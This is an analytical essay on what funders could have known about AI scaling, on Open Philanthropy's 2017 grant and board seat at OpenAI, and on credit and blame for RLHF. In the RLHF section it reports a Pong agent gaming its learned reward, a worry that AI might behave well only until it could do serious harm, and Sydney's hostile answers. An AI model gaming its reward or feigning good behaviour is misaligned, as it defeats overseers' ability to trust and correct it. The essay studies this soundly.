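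From September 2020, funders could consult a draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that forecast when transformative AI would be developed. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when someone could afford it. She put the chance at about 15% by 2036 and the median date at about 2050. In August 2022 she revised these to 35% and 2040. She made the revision before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot's success can't explain it, but too late to inform decisions made in 2021.

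### What a scaling law does not predict

A scaling law for loss can be used to forecast how well a model will predict text on average, but not which abilities it will have. Three-digit addition, for example, affects only a tiny fraction of the words on the internet, so a model can learn it with barely any effect on its average loss. Kaplan and colleagues recognised this and wrote that smooth improvements "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

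GPT-2 and GPT-3 illustrate how loosely loss is connected to performance on particular tests. On a standard collection of news text, GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word was about equal to a choice among 36 equally likely words, and GPT-3's to a choice among 20 or 21. Loss therefore fell by only about 16%. Yet the score on the search-query questions, without examples in the prompt, rose from 4% to almost 15%, and the score on a test of conversation about a passage rose from 55 to 81.5 out of 100. With examples, GPT-3 got 30% of the search questions right. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another, and nobody could have predicted this mix of results from the loss curve.

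The law for loss has held up well since. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used up to 10,000 times less computing power. But OpenAI claims to have predicted only some aspects of performance this way.

Earnings are even less directly tied to loss. A model has to be useful, cheap to run and acceptable to customers before it makes money, and a loss curve does not directly measure any of these. One reader of the spring 2021 post objected that AI had to pay for itself through working applications, and asked what money anyone had made to cover GPT-3's estimated cost of $5 million to $12 million. The objection was reasonable at the time, a year after GPT-3 and a year and a half before ChatGPT.

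### What insiders believed

Some researchers were more confident than the published record suggests. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo describes a long document that Amodei wrote around 2018 but never released. In it, Amodei argued for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly the view that scale matters more than clever design. Ngo thinks the closest public texts are Branwen's essay and *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 piece in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power work best in the long run.

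Ngo also recalls a talk that Jan Leike gave to DeepMind's safety team in 2019. Leike argued on similar grounds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities, was about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at DeepMind was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of its founders.

These memories of seven or eight years ago were written down after language models had succeeded, so hindsight bias may have distorted them, though a specific document or talk is harder to misremember than a general mood. Ngo calls the early believers' view "directionally correct" because progress was faster than almost anyone expected, but "literally wrong" because Amodei and Leike expected AGI to exist by now.

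Ngo's account of DeepMind suggests that the importance of scaling was hard to foresee. DeepMind employed some of the best AI researchers in the world, but he says it paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. Its senior scientists had other theories, such as that an AI would need to learn by acting in a simulated world. If experts whose job was to build AGI could read the same papers and choose a different approach, it is hard to call a philanthropist careless for being unsure.

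A well-connected philanthropist could learn more than an ordinary careful reader, though. Amodei had been advising Karnofsky since at least 2016. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Cotra and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, for discussing their work or commenting on drafts. By early 2021 the community's funders were also paying for research on scaling. Open Philanthropy partly supported Kaplan's work on *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), and the donor organisation Survival and Flourishing paid for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). The funders were by then better placed than an ordinary careful reader, so critics can fairly hold them to a higher standard.

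### Foreseeing what the companies would do

A person could have been right about scaling without foreseeing how AI laboratories would behave. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take money from investors. None of the surveys, forecasts or papers above predicted this. When Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it planned to check later whether OpenAI was still a leading research group and still shared Open Philanthropy's views on risk. Its list of follow-up questions did not include whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

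Information public by July 2018 supported a prediction that a nonprofit like OpenAI would either fall behind or look for commercial money. OpenAI's original backers had pledged $1 billion. On Carey's figures, the cost of the largest experiment would rise from $10 million to $1 billion in 2.3 to 2.8 years, so a single experiment would use up the entire pledge by about early 2021. OpenAI had also pointed out in May 2018 that most computing power for neural networks went into running finished models, and that companies could redirect those chips to training or afford many more. Carey didn't make this prediction about OpenAI, because his article was about how long the growth in computing power could last.

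The inference would have been right partly by luck. Spending did not follow the trend, and GPT-3 cost a small fraction of $1 billion. But laboratories raise money for the experiments they expect to run, and OpenAI expected growth. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told a congressional hearing in 2018 that the trend would continue for another five years.

None of this arithmetic was available in early 2017. Someone could still have worried in general terms that an ambitious laboratory would outgrow its donors, but that worry is a judgment about institutions, and the scaling literature would have added little to it.

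### March 2017, November 2018 and May 2021

In March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended the OpenAI grant, a careful reader could believe that transformative AI had perhaps a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and that deep learning was the likeliest route. Only scattered early results on scaling laws for language models had been published. Nothing known then would have justified confidence that predicting text would lead to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI would build it. Critics who say the funder should have foreseen an AI company racing to sell language models expect a prediction that the technical evidence could not support, though they may have a case about the risks of funding any laboratory that works at the frontier.

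By November 2018, when MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private by default, the same reader had the Baidu results and OpenAI's analysis of computing power. The reader could reasonably expect that larger models would keep improving and that leading laboratories would soon need a great deal of money. The reader could also reasonably expect computing power to keep growing tenfold a year for a while, though this turned out to be false. GPT-2 was still three months away, and the best public measurements suggested that language improved more slowly with data than the other three fields.

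By May 2021, when Anthropic announced its first funding round, scaling was no longer a fringe idea. People who knew of Kaplan's scaling law, GPT-3 and Branwen's essay could confidently expect a larger language model to predict text better, and probably to do more. They couldn't know how soon the law would fail, since GPT-3 was already within the range where Kaplan and colleagues thought the law might break down. No one had good evidence that chatbots would earn billions. The commercial pressure on laboratories was much easier to see than in 2017, because OpenAI had already given in to it.

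## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to build a relationship with a laboratory that might become important. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", although it also thought that supporting OpenAI would probably do some good in itself. Open Philanthropy did not have to foresee ChatGPT to justify the grant, so a fair judgment depends less on what people knew about scaling than on whether $30 million and a board seat were a sensible way to influence an AI laboratory.

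### Terms and reasoning

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it chose, and a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy received no equity for the grant. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

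Open Philanthropy wanted to build close relationships with industry organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It expected them to strongly influence whether people could do useful safety research, whether other researchers respected that work, and how policy discussions went if transformative AI came soon. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, but DeepMind belonged to Google, so a charity could easily support only OpenAI with a grant.

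By Ben Hoffman's count, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants put together. Open Philanthropy said it would be too difficult to communicate its full thinking, but it gave several reasons. The most important was that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI arriving that soon at 10% or more, so the funder could expect the grant to matter little in most futures and still think it worthwhile. It also distrusted plans for more than ten years ahead, and preferred being able to react to events over backing any particular line of research.

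The argument is coherent, but it makes the grant hard to evaluate. A funder that pays for the ability to react, rather than for research papers it can later read, has to say what it reacted to and what changed as a result.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and Karnofsky's housemates, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are relevant to its reasoning because it had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates, though it had also consulted safety organisations and other laboratories.

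### Objections in 2015 and 2017

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) within days of OpenAI's launch, when its founders were promising to make their work available to everyone. He imagined a Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing them, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on.

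The argument assumes that AI could jump quickly from far below human intelligence to far above it, which Alexander called a "hard takeoff", and that such an AI would be hard to control. He granted that OpenAI's approach made sense if progress was slow and control was easy.

Open Philanthropy knew of this objection, since it listed the essay among its sources. It said that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which might reduce risk or increase it. But OpenAI had since written that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements".

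OpenAI's private views were consistent with that reassurance. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes a 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. In a longer excerpt on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Sutskever gives nearly the same reason as Alexander: open-sourcing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, "for recruitment purposes".

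OpenAI became so much less open that Elon Musk, another co-founder, complained about it in a 2024 lawsuit. Alexander's main warning was therefore not about what people now blame the grant for. The end of his essay comes closer, where he feared that laboratories were competing so hard for speed that they would sacrifice every other value to avoid being overtaken. But he saw OpenAI as a desperate response to that race, while later critics see it as a cause.

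Hoffman did call it a cause. His essay came out after the grant, so Open Philanthropy couldn't have weighed it beforehand, but it shows what an outsider could see at the time. If OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, he argued, then a strong second laboratory would take away the comfortable lead that might have let DeepMind slow down and check its work. If it wasn't, which he thought more likely, OpenAI would draw money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups like MIRI.

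Christiano, commenting on the essay in a personal capacity, thought that another well-intentioned lab was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. He asked what Hoffman would do in Musk's place if he believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively. Other readers pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had large research groups, and that DeepMind's victories at Go had done far more than OpenAI to provoke competition in Asia. These are good reasons to think Hoffman exaggerated OpenAI's effect on the race, but they don't show that he was wrong to think it made the race more intense, and OpenAI did become one of DeepMind's main rivals.

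An argument against OpenAI's existence is an argument against the grant only if the grant made OpenAI larger or more respectable. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, addressed respectability. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman replied that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement from the main funder of AI safety. He worried that someone deciding what to work on a year later would see the grant and conclude that experts approved of OpenAI.

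This objection has held up well. When Greenblatt praised the grant in 2023, the main downside he could imagine was that it had implicitly endorsed OpenAI and led people in the community to take jobs there. Nobody has measured how many did so because of the grant, and Greenblatt doubted that it accounted for most of them. Hoffman's objections were also selective. He thought that building and sharing weak AI systems was probably very good, and he did not think the personal ties would be damning on their own, since Open Philanthropy's much smaller grant to MIRI had involved just as many.

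Sarah Constantin, commenting under Hoffman's first essay, was more concerned about the ties, writing that from the outside the grant "looks like nepotism". She argued that personal connections are a normal way to find candidates, but that some impersonal test should then decide between them. She also predicted, accurately, that a funder which supports whichever organisation it can influence most, rather than the best one, would struggle to account for its spending in public, because all of that influence happens in private.

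Neither Alexander nor Hoffman predicted that OpenAI would need investors and set up a company to attract them. Hoffman came nearest. Commenting on OpenAI's informal assurances about openness, he made the sound but general point that "winks by insiders" were worth little compared with institutional incentives.

### How much the $30 million mattered

Hoffman's 3% is the grant as a share of pledges of up to $1 billion. The grant was a much larger share of the money OpenAI actually had. The nonprofit spent $28.7 million in 2017, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, so a $10 million instalment would have covered 35% of that year's spending. The table shows each instalment as a share of OpenAI's contributions, assuming one arrived in each calendar year.

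| Year | Contributions to OpenAI | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $33.2 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | 30% |

Contributions from 2016 to 2020 came to about $133 million, so Open Philanthropy gave about 23% of the total. That total is consistent with OpenAI (2024), which says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

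A careful funder could have suspected some of this in 2017. A commenter under Hoffman's second essay pointed out that $1 billion in pledges could yield far less than $1 billion in cash. The funder would have had more trouble foreseeing how soon Musk would stop giving. Musk told a court that he had given roughly $38 million, counting rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* dates his contributions from December 2015 to May 2017, two months after the grant. According to the Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that Musk had been donating $5 million a quarter, twice Open Philanthropy's rate, and that losing this money left OpenAI close to running out of cash.

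Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has defended it on a forum, putting the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He is plainly right, since OpenAI had been running for more than a year when the grant was made. The more serious criticism is that OpenAI would have moved more slowly without the grant, because it would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors.

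Moskovitz also responded to this criticism. He reread messages from 2016, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company sooner, or its other early donors might have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI progress and was sceptical that it had sped it up. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but he did check the old messages instead of trusting his memory.

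His main scenario is plausible. According to the tax filings, OpenAI spent about $4.3 million a month in 2018. At that rate the whole grant would have lasted seven months, and the first two instalments less than five. So the grant may have delayed OpenAI's commercial turn by months, but probably not by years.

One forum user objected that research is too unpredictable for this kind of reasoning. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing something impressive enough to attract large investors. With $100 million from other donors, OpenAI's chance of at least one such success is

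1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Another $30 million raises the chance to 73%. But if the other donors had supplied $1 billion, success would already have been almost certain, and the extra $30 million would have added only about a thousandth of a percentage point. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how much the grant's effect depends on whether the pledges were real.

Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller milestones along the way. He also said that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the pledged money. This second point is weak because, according to the filings, most of that money never arrived.

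There is better evidence that other donors would have replaced the grant. Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors. In February 2018 OpenAI announced several new donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and said that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was giving significantly more than before. Some of them could probably have replaced part of Open Philanthropy's money, although they may have donated partly because Open Philanthropy had endorsed OpenAI. The money itself probably sped up or slowed OpenAI's progress by months at most, and it isn't clear which.

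### Later verdicts

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky said the grant was neither one of Open Philanthropy's better grants nor one of its worse ones. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, but guessed that without OpenAI, a company less interested in the risks would have been doing similar work. He also thought the board seat had been valuable because it gave Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

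Greenblatt's verdict is much more favorable but rests on similar reasons. He thought the seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had increased its emphasis on alignment, for a fairly small amount of money. He also estimated that people from the community who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. His praise therefore depends on attributing much of the influence, but little of the acceleration, to the grant. That may be right, but someone who thinks the endorsement mattered more could accept all his other estimates and reach the opposite verdict.

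Other people's opinions moved with the news. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one forum member promptly said that the grant seemed to have paid off. Another replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If that grew 4.2-fold a year, as the computing power used in training had been doing, it would be

4.2^4 ≈ 311

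times as large by 2027, and the promised share would be less than 0.1% of it. In November 2023, the day after the board removed Altman, someone else wrote that the grant still looked like a good bet, and gave the time of writing to the minute. Altman was back within days. None of this changed what Open Philanthropy could have known in March 2017.

Stephen Fowler took the strongest opposing position, arguing in 2024 that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any role in AI safety decisions again. He thought OpenAI was clearly putting capabilities ahead of safety, and that this had always been the default outcome because people and companies rarely turn down enormous profits. He also thought the grant had made OpenAI look safer than it was while doing little for its governance, and could instead have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade.

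Several people replied that Fowler had not shown the grant was a bad decision when Open Philanthropy made it. The grant was meant to buy influence, and OpenAI's later conduct does not settle whether that was worth trying. One person also noted that when the board removed Altman, prediction markets implied a substantial chance that he would stay out. If Altman had stayed out, Fowler would probably not have called the effect on governance disappointing. This is a fair point about luck, and it applies equally to anyone who would have called the grant a triumph in that case.

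Fowler's claim about the default outcome is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what people could have expected. One reply suggested the right test, which is whether anyone predicted that outcome at the time. A participant in the discussion had argued publicly since 2018 that bad incentives would defeat attempts to influence laboratories from the inside, but those arguments began a year after the grant. OpenAI was also still a nonprofit in March 2017.

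According to OpenAI's own timeline, it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars, and by September Musk had created a for-profit corporation for it. Open Philanthropy was talking to OpenAI's leaders around the time they realised this. It could reasonably have asked how they planned to pay for their research once the donations ran out, and whether the nonprofit would then keep control.

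### The missing review

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the three-year grant, and it chose its questions in advance. It would check OpenAI's standing and its views on risk, and ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought. To decide on renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

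The deeper review was due in about 2020. In 2022 someone who couldn't find it asked on a forum whether it had been published, and nobody could point to it. Open Philanthropy's page on the grant still had no review in July 2025, and none appears to have come out since, though Open Philanthropy may have done one privately. From 2019 OpenAI could raise money from investors, so the lack of further grants is weak evidence for the questioner's suspicion that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed.

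Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board gave Open Philanthropy something to review. Filings on ProPublica list him as a director from 2017 to 2021. The board approved the for-profit company after Musk left in February 2018, so Open Philanthropy's representative had a formal say in the most important decision OpenAI made in those years. The public doesn't know what he argued for, whether he won any concessions, or whether he thought the change was a mistake.

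Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure how much anyone could legally share, and added that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. Another forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy saying that the grant had led to positive changes, which she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This recollection may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it because it is second-hand and doesn't specify the changes.

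### Engagement, price, conflicts and follow-up

The choice to engage with OpenAI was reasonable. Few organisations were seriously trying to build transformative AI, only one of the obvious candidates could easily take a donation, and a director can raise concerns that an outside critic can't. Christiano (2026) gave a similar reason for taking a seat himself in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. The biggest weakness in Open Philanthropy's published case is that it never discussed whether the grant might speed up dangerous research. Open Philanthropy knew that OpenAI worked mostly on capabilities, so the risk was obvious, and hits-based giving doesn't excuse leaving it out.

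The price is harder to defend. Moskovitz recalled that Altman had made a friendly offer to join in, with no hard feelings if the funder declined. Perhaps a smaller grant would have bought the same access, though Moskovitz also said that young organisations normally give board seats to *major* backers. Open Philanthropy explained why it valued the partnership, but not why it paid $30 million when $10 million might have been enough. It could also have started by funding the safety research that OpenAI had asked about. That would have carried less risk of paying for capabilities, though it might not have come with a board seat.

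Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts of interest well but managed them poorly. Few foundations would tell the public who their director lives with and is going to marry. But disclosure only helps readers discount a judgment; it doesn't improve the judgment. Open Philanthropy described no step to offset the ties, such as asking someone without friends at OpenAI to argue against the grant. The same ties later affected the board seat, which Karnofsky gave up in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic in 2017, but a director engaged to the sister of a senior employee was likely to face a conflict eventually.

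As far as the public can tell, the follow-up was the worst part of the decision. Legal limits may explain why Open Philanthropy hasn't described particular board discussions, but they don't so easily explain why it hasn't said whether the review took place, or whether it concluded that the partnership had been worth the money. Open Philanthropy chose the questions itself and still hasn't answered them publicly, and that criticism doesn't depend on what became of OpenAI.

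## Training with human feedback: credit and blame for the same research

In June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to OpenAI, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a way of training AI systems on people's judgments, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and his co-author Amodei were Open Philanthropy's two technical advisers at OpenAI. Over the next five years OpenAI adapted the method to language models, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way.

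People now credit research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with making AI models more helpful and better behaved. They also blame it for making chatbots good enough to sell, which drew billions of dollars into a race between laboratories. The two claims are compatible, since a chatbot that does what people ask is easier to sell. But both assume that RLHF made a large difference to ChatGPT and that nobody else would have developed it soon.

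### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In a game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, and a system that follows a rough formula may score highly without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues had the system learn the reward from people instead, in three steps that ran side by side:

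1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. The system practises, adjusting its behavior to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.

The reward model gives each clip a score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

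e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Chess ratings work much the same way.

The reward model stood in for a person most of the time, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. But when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes earned the predicted reward without playing well. It learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the ball in play endlessly.

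For language models, OpenAI added a stage at the beginning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. This produced data quickly, since ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, the researchers trained the model to score well on a reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had only imitated people. This limited how far the model could exploit the reward model's mistakes. They called the result InstructGPT.

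### What the researchers were trying to do

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gave a safety motive for its method, citing worries that AI systems' objectives might not match people's values. It argued that communicating our real objectives to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing those worries. It also called the method a step towards practical uses of reinforcement learning, so the researchers expected from the start that it would make AI more useful.

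Christiano (2023) explained his reasons more fully in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge its actions and train it on those judgments. He expected this to run into problems eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well only until it could do serious harm. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI assistants help people judge things they couldn't judge alone. But most machine learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in these later problems because they thought human judgments were too expensive to train on at all, and he worked on RLHF to change their minds.

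The 2017 paper's abstract supports this defence, because it also emphasises reducing the cost of human oversight enough to make it practical. Without that earlier evidence, a defence written just after ChatGPT's success could easily be a rationalisation.

Christiano tried the method on language models almost immediately, building a prototype in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher. It didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then led a team that finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019. In January 2022, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for OpenAI's paying developers, the first time the company had used its alignment research in a product.

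According to *What just happened?*, ChatGPT also inherited much of its code from WebGPT, a system that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who was working on WebGPT, presented it as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

### What the 1.3-billion-parameter result shows

OpenAI's most quoted finding is that its labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Christiano had written that imitation works "nearly as well" as RLHF. Ngo cites the finding against him, but mistakenly describes the larger model as having gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on the contractors' written answers. It was plain GPT-3, with no training in following instructions, and the smaller model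 had learned from both written answers and RLHF. The comparison therefore can't show which of the two mattered.

Ouyang and colleagues found that 73% of the time, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had only imitated people. Against plain GPT-3, the figure was 85%. So RLHF added something that labellers noticed, and saying that imitation works "nearly as well" seems too generous. But the RLHF model had also learned from tens of thousands of additional prompts, and the paper doesn't show what OpenAI would have achieved by putting the same effort into collecting more written answers.

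The alignment researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo that OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same people who then judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this by also testing labellers who had produced none of the training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, although they came from the same contracting firms.

Human preferences also don't measure a model's knowledge or safety. The small InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on a test of common falsehoods. Across sizes, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when the answer should have come only from a supplied text (21% vs. 41%). However, they also usually followed harmful instructions, and when asked for toxic text, their output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

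### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published his retrospective, replied that ChatGPT had been worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was free, that anyone could use it, and that OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary people instead of developers. He also thought people had underestimated language models and would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

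Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that figure, and guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into building AGI and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF.

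In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Taking 0.3% as an example,

0.003 × 1,461 days ≈ 4 days,

which fits his estimate of "a few days". All these numbers are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but they do show that someone can blame RLHF for a real speed-up and still think it was small.

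In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that gave hostile and erratic answers. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka later concluded from this case that RLHF was the difference between a product that could succeed commercially and one that couldn't. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. Ngo later stated as fact that Sydney had no RLHF, but in the original discussion this was only Branwen's guess.

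Even with OpenAI's own products, it's hard to separate the effects of better training and a better interface. Developers had InstructGPT models by default for ten months before ChatGPT, with nothing like the same excitement, which suggests that the free chat window made the difference. But OpenAI noted that it had trained those models by a "slightly different" method, and according to comments under Christiano's retrospective, developers got a successor trained with full RLHF only a few days before ChatGPT appeared. The public therefore got the better training and the better interface almost together.

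### Whether others would have developed it

Commercial laboratories had obvious reasons to want models that follow instructions. RLHF also wasn't wholly new. The 2017 paper cites a long line of research on learning from human ratings and describes its algorithm as following the same basic approach as one from 2012. By 2021, other researchers had trained language models to follow instructions using collections of standard language tasks. InstructGPT beat OpenAI's versions of two of these models in almost four out of five comparisons, so this method was a substitute for RLHF, though an inferior one.

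It is less clear that anyone else would have used RLHF on large language models as early as OpenAI did. Habryka argued that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, but this hardly weakens his point, because Irving led that project after moving from OpenAI. RLHF also wasn't an obvious next step for everyone. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said of Sparrow, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy."

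One commenter told Christiano that if companies were always going to develop RLHF, his work made no difference either way. He replied, correctly, that doing things sooner matters, but this applies to the harm as well as the good. If safety researchers got a year's head start on studying RLHF, companies may also have got a sellable chatbot sooner. Christiano's defence holds only if the head start was worth more than the acceleration. He thinks it was, mainly because RLHF mattered little to profits in its early years.

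### Steerable models and luck

Another problem with the credit claim is that the method succeeded only once the models were good enough. Christiano's 2017 prototype used the same basic idea as InstructGPT but did not work. The biggest change between the two was that OpenAI had trained far better language models. In a passage Ngo quotes, Irving recalled that his team struggled for a while to get models to obey instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

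RLHF training for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what GPT-3 needed. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. More than 96% of the training data was in English, but the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Nobody had designed it to generalise like this, and a safety strategy deserves little credit for how well pretrained models happened to respond.

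RLHF's success with language models owed something to planning as well as luck. Christiano says that in 2017 he already considered language models the most important place to study RLHF, and he did build a prototype that year. Amodei justified scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by arguing that alignment research needed stronger models. If scaling counts as part of the safety strategy, the safety community gets more of the credit for steerable models, but also more of the blame for the AI race.

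People still disagree about how well this kind of training works. In a 2026 reply to Ngo, Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise AI, argued that current models could do great damage but mostly don't. He thought this was probably in large part because developers had built them from language models, though he accepted that they sometimes do moderate harm. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought that in most cases "we 'got lucky'". He also mentioned in his essay that OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed preferences that implied valuing Nigerian lives about 20 times as highly as American ones, which OpenAI presumably never intended. So current training makes models cooperative most of the time without giving developers reliable control over what they value. Neither man's evidence shows how much RLHF itself contributed, and Marks is assessing work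 that his own team does.

### The choice made in 2017

Christiano's decision to work on RLHF in 2017 looks reasonable. Researchers disagreed about whether human judgments were too expensive to train on, and a fairly cheap experiment could settle the question. He considered simulating the feedback, but Amodei persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. At that time language models couldn't hold a conversation, and nothing in the technical evidence pointed to a chatbot business.

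The 2017 paper mentions practical uses only as a benefit, though its authors could have foreseen in general terms that more useful AI would attract more investment. The earliest specific objection that came up in the later dispute is Habryka's. He recalls arguing in the two years before ChatGPT that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and he recalls Christiano answering that if so, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. That answer was weak because most of the industry had recently overlooked scaling too. Habryka had identified the right mechanism, but he made the argument about four years after the paper came out.

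Christiano finds a different criticism more compelling, that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else. He had expected the remedies for RLHF's weaknesses to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well even on GPT-3. This weakens his case for starting early, but he could hardly have known it in 2017, when no language model was nearly large enough to test the remedies on.

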